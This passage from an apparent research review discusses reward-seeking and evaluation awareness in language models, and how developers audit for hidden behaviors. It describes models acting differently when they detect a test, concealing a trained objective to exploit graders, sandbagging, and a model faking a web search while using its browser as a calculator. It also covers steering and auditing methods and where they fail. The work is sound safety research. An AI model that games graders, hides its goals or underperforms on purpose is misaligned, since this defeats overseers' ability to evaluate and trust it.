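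These results come from one company's training run, which included no safety training, so they don't show how strong reward-seeking is in released models. The method changes the model's weights but measures only its outputs, so it gives evidence about what causes the behavior without locating the mechanism. It could be useful when tools for studying a model's internals aren't good enough.

Models with motivations other than reward-seeking might also follow the grader in tests and then behave differently in deployment. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* describes the classic reward-seeker as a model that aims for high reward in the current episode, and argues that several related motivations are about as plausible and carry different risks.

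### Which traits training spreads

*Physics of RL* uses a mathematical toy model to give one reason to expect more reward-seeking as training grows. It compares reward-seeking, where a model works out what earns reward and does it, with habits that earn high reward in one environment without any thought of reward. If 10,000 training steps are split equally among 100 environments, training reinforces each of these habits in only 100 steps but can reinforce reward-seeking in all 10,000. Reward-seeking may therefore overtake the specialized habits even if it starts out much rarer.

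In the toy model, more diverse training can offset reward-seeking being rarer at the start. The boundary between the two outcomes is nearly a straight line when both quantities are plotted on log scales. *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (van der Weij et al., December 2026) presents a more general mathematical framework for why traits spread during reinforcement learning. It also predicts that more varied training, at the same total compute, favors strategies that work across many environments.

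This complicates the use of varied training to prevent goal misgeneralization. Varying the training levels teaches an agent to look for the coin, because running right no longer works. But a policy that looks for whatever the grader rewards succeeds on every level as long as a grader is present, so varied training may strengthen that goal even as it removes the goal of running right. These are models of training, however, and neither predicts how strong the effect will be in a particular language model.

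### Internal signs of evaluation awareness

Signs of testing occur in nearly all tests, so developers can look for the activations that represent them and check for evaluation awareness that the model doesn't mention. Internal evidence is less useful for finding a secret trigger, which doesn't occur in any test and so may leave no sign in ordinary activations.

Developers report some of these checks in system cards, the documents that accompany new models, and Højmark and colleagues cite two of Anthropic's. For Claude Opus 4.8, a monitor on the model's activations detected awareness of the grader in about 5% of sampled training episodes. Anthropic also reported that Claude Fable 5 increasingly tracked whether it could exploit its environment for reward, and that this could affect its behavior.

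cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, discusses the system card for Mythos 5.2. For each transcript of an automated audit, an investigating model examined the internal activity with interpretability tools, and a judge gave the transcript a score from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means that the model internally treated the situation as a test and that this was connected to a specific choice it made. Mythos 5.2 reached this level in 43% of transcripts, compared with 36% for Claude Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5.

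Anthropic's 43% and AISI's 96% are compatible because they come from different tests and measure different things. AISI counted runs in which the model considered that it might be in a test, while Anthropic required internal evidence that this awareness had shaped a choice. Neither figure measures how behavior would change without the awareness. cheema makes this criticism of the system card, which gives little or no estimate of the direction or size of the effect.

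If a new version of a model comments on being tested more often, its reasoning about tests may not have changed much. According to *Evaluation Awareness*, a digest of another system card, Claude Mythos Preview commented on being tested about 30% more often than Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic attributed the increase mainly to more refusals and to changes in their wording, and found no large change in the model's reasoning about tests.

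Researchers can measure the effect directly with steering. They find directions in the activations that represent "this is a test", suppress them during the test, and compare the model's behavior with and without the change. If this works, the model treats every test input as real, and the test measures m₀. In the earlier example, the rate of misbehavior would rise from 0 to 1%, close to the deployment rate of 0.95%. Apollo Research notes that Anthropic used steering in its alignment evaluation of Mythos Preview, and argues that outside evaluators need enough access to do the same.

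Steering relies on the assumption that suppressing the directions leaves the model computing what it would in real use. The suppression may be incomplete, backup mechanisms may compensate for it, or it may damage other computations and cause misbehavior that wouldn't occur in deployment. Comparing steered tests with simulated deployment would help check the assumption, because both are meant to reproduce how the model behaves when it isn't treating its input as a test.

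### Audits of implanted behaviors

To compare tools that use internals with tools that use only outputs, researchers need models with a known hidden behavior. Marks and colleagues at Anthropic built one for *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025) by training a language model to exploit errors in the systems that grade AI responses and to conceal that it was doing so. Four teams then tried to find out what was wrong with it. The three with access to the weights and training data succeeded, while the fourth, which could only send the model messages, failed.

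The three successful teams could also search the training data, so their success is less clear evidence for internal tools than it seems. Internals may be most useful for suggesting what to search for in that data. A company can audit its own model this way, but an outsider with only the weights could not.

Later comparisons have been less favorable. In December 2025, AISI published the results of an auditing game that tested ten methods for detecting sandbagging, or deliberately doing badly on a test. Methods that used activations showed more promise than those that used only outputs, but the auditors still couldn't reliably tell sandbagging models from ordinary ones. Further training on correct answers brought out the hidden abilities, but it sometimes improved ordinary models too, so an improvement didn't prove that a model had been sandbagging.

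In *AuditBench* (2026), Sheshadri and colleagues built 56 models with 14 kinds of hidden behavior, such as secretly favoring a country, and had an AI agent investigate them with different sets of tools. Tools that read the models' internals sometimes helped, but the agent did best with tools that only queried the model, especially those that used another model to write varied prompts. Some tools gave useful evidence on their own but did not make the agent more successful, because it also had to choose the right tool and interpret the result.

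In its *Interpretability team priorities update* of December 2026, Anthropic's interpretability team shifted from trying to fully explain a network to work that could improve safety within 18 months. The team sees promise in tools that translate internal activity into text and already uses such tools in monitoring, but does not yet consider them reliable enough to be a primary defense. For a forecaster, they are more useful for choosing which behaviors to test than for ruling out hidden ones.

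### Whether implanted behaviors resemble natural ones

Researchers can score an audit of a model with an implanted behavior because they know the right answer. Implanted behaviors are reasonable stand-ins for natural misbehavior if the auditing tools exploit something the two share, such as an internal representation of the grader's preferences, but poor ones if the tools exploit traces of the implanting. For example, a short fine-tuning run on one odd behavior may leave a concentrated change in the weights that weight-difference methods can find easily, while a tendency that grows over months of varied training may leave nothing comparable.

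In AuditBench, models that had learned a behavior from documents describing it were easier to audit than models that had learned it from demonstrations. The success rate of an audit therefore depends on the method used to implant the behavior, and nobody knows which method, if any, resembles ordinary training. Auditors in auditing games also usually know that there is something to find, whereas a developer with a new model doesn't, and so needs to know how often a tool raises false alarms on models with no hidden behavior.

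Højmark and colleagues use implanted behaviors only to validate their measure. They check that it responds correctly in models trained to please a known authority, then apply it to a training run in which nobody had implanted reward-seeking. The check can expose a bad measure, but passing it doesn't guarantee that the measure works equally well on tendencies that arise in other ways.

Natural misbehavior can also serve as a test once it is known. Calculator hacking first appeared, unintentionally, with GPT-5.1. The model used its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched for something. Williams and colleagues later ran their automated audit on a simulated deployment of that model and found that the audit would have revealed the behavior before release. They call this limited evidence because it covers only one fairly common behavior. Researchers could test internal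 tools the same way on older models whose later misbehavior is on record, but those records contain only misbehavior that somebody eventually noticed.
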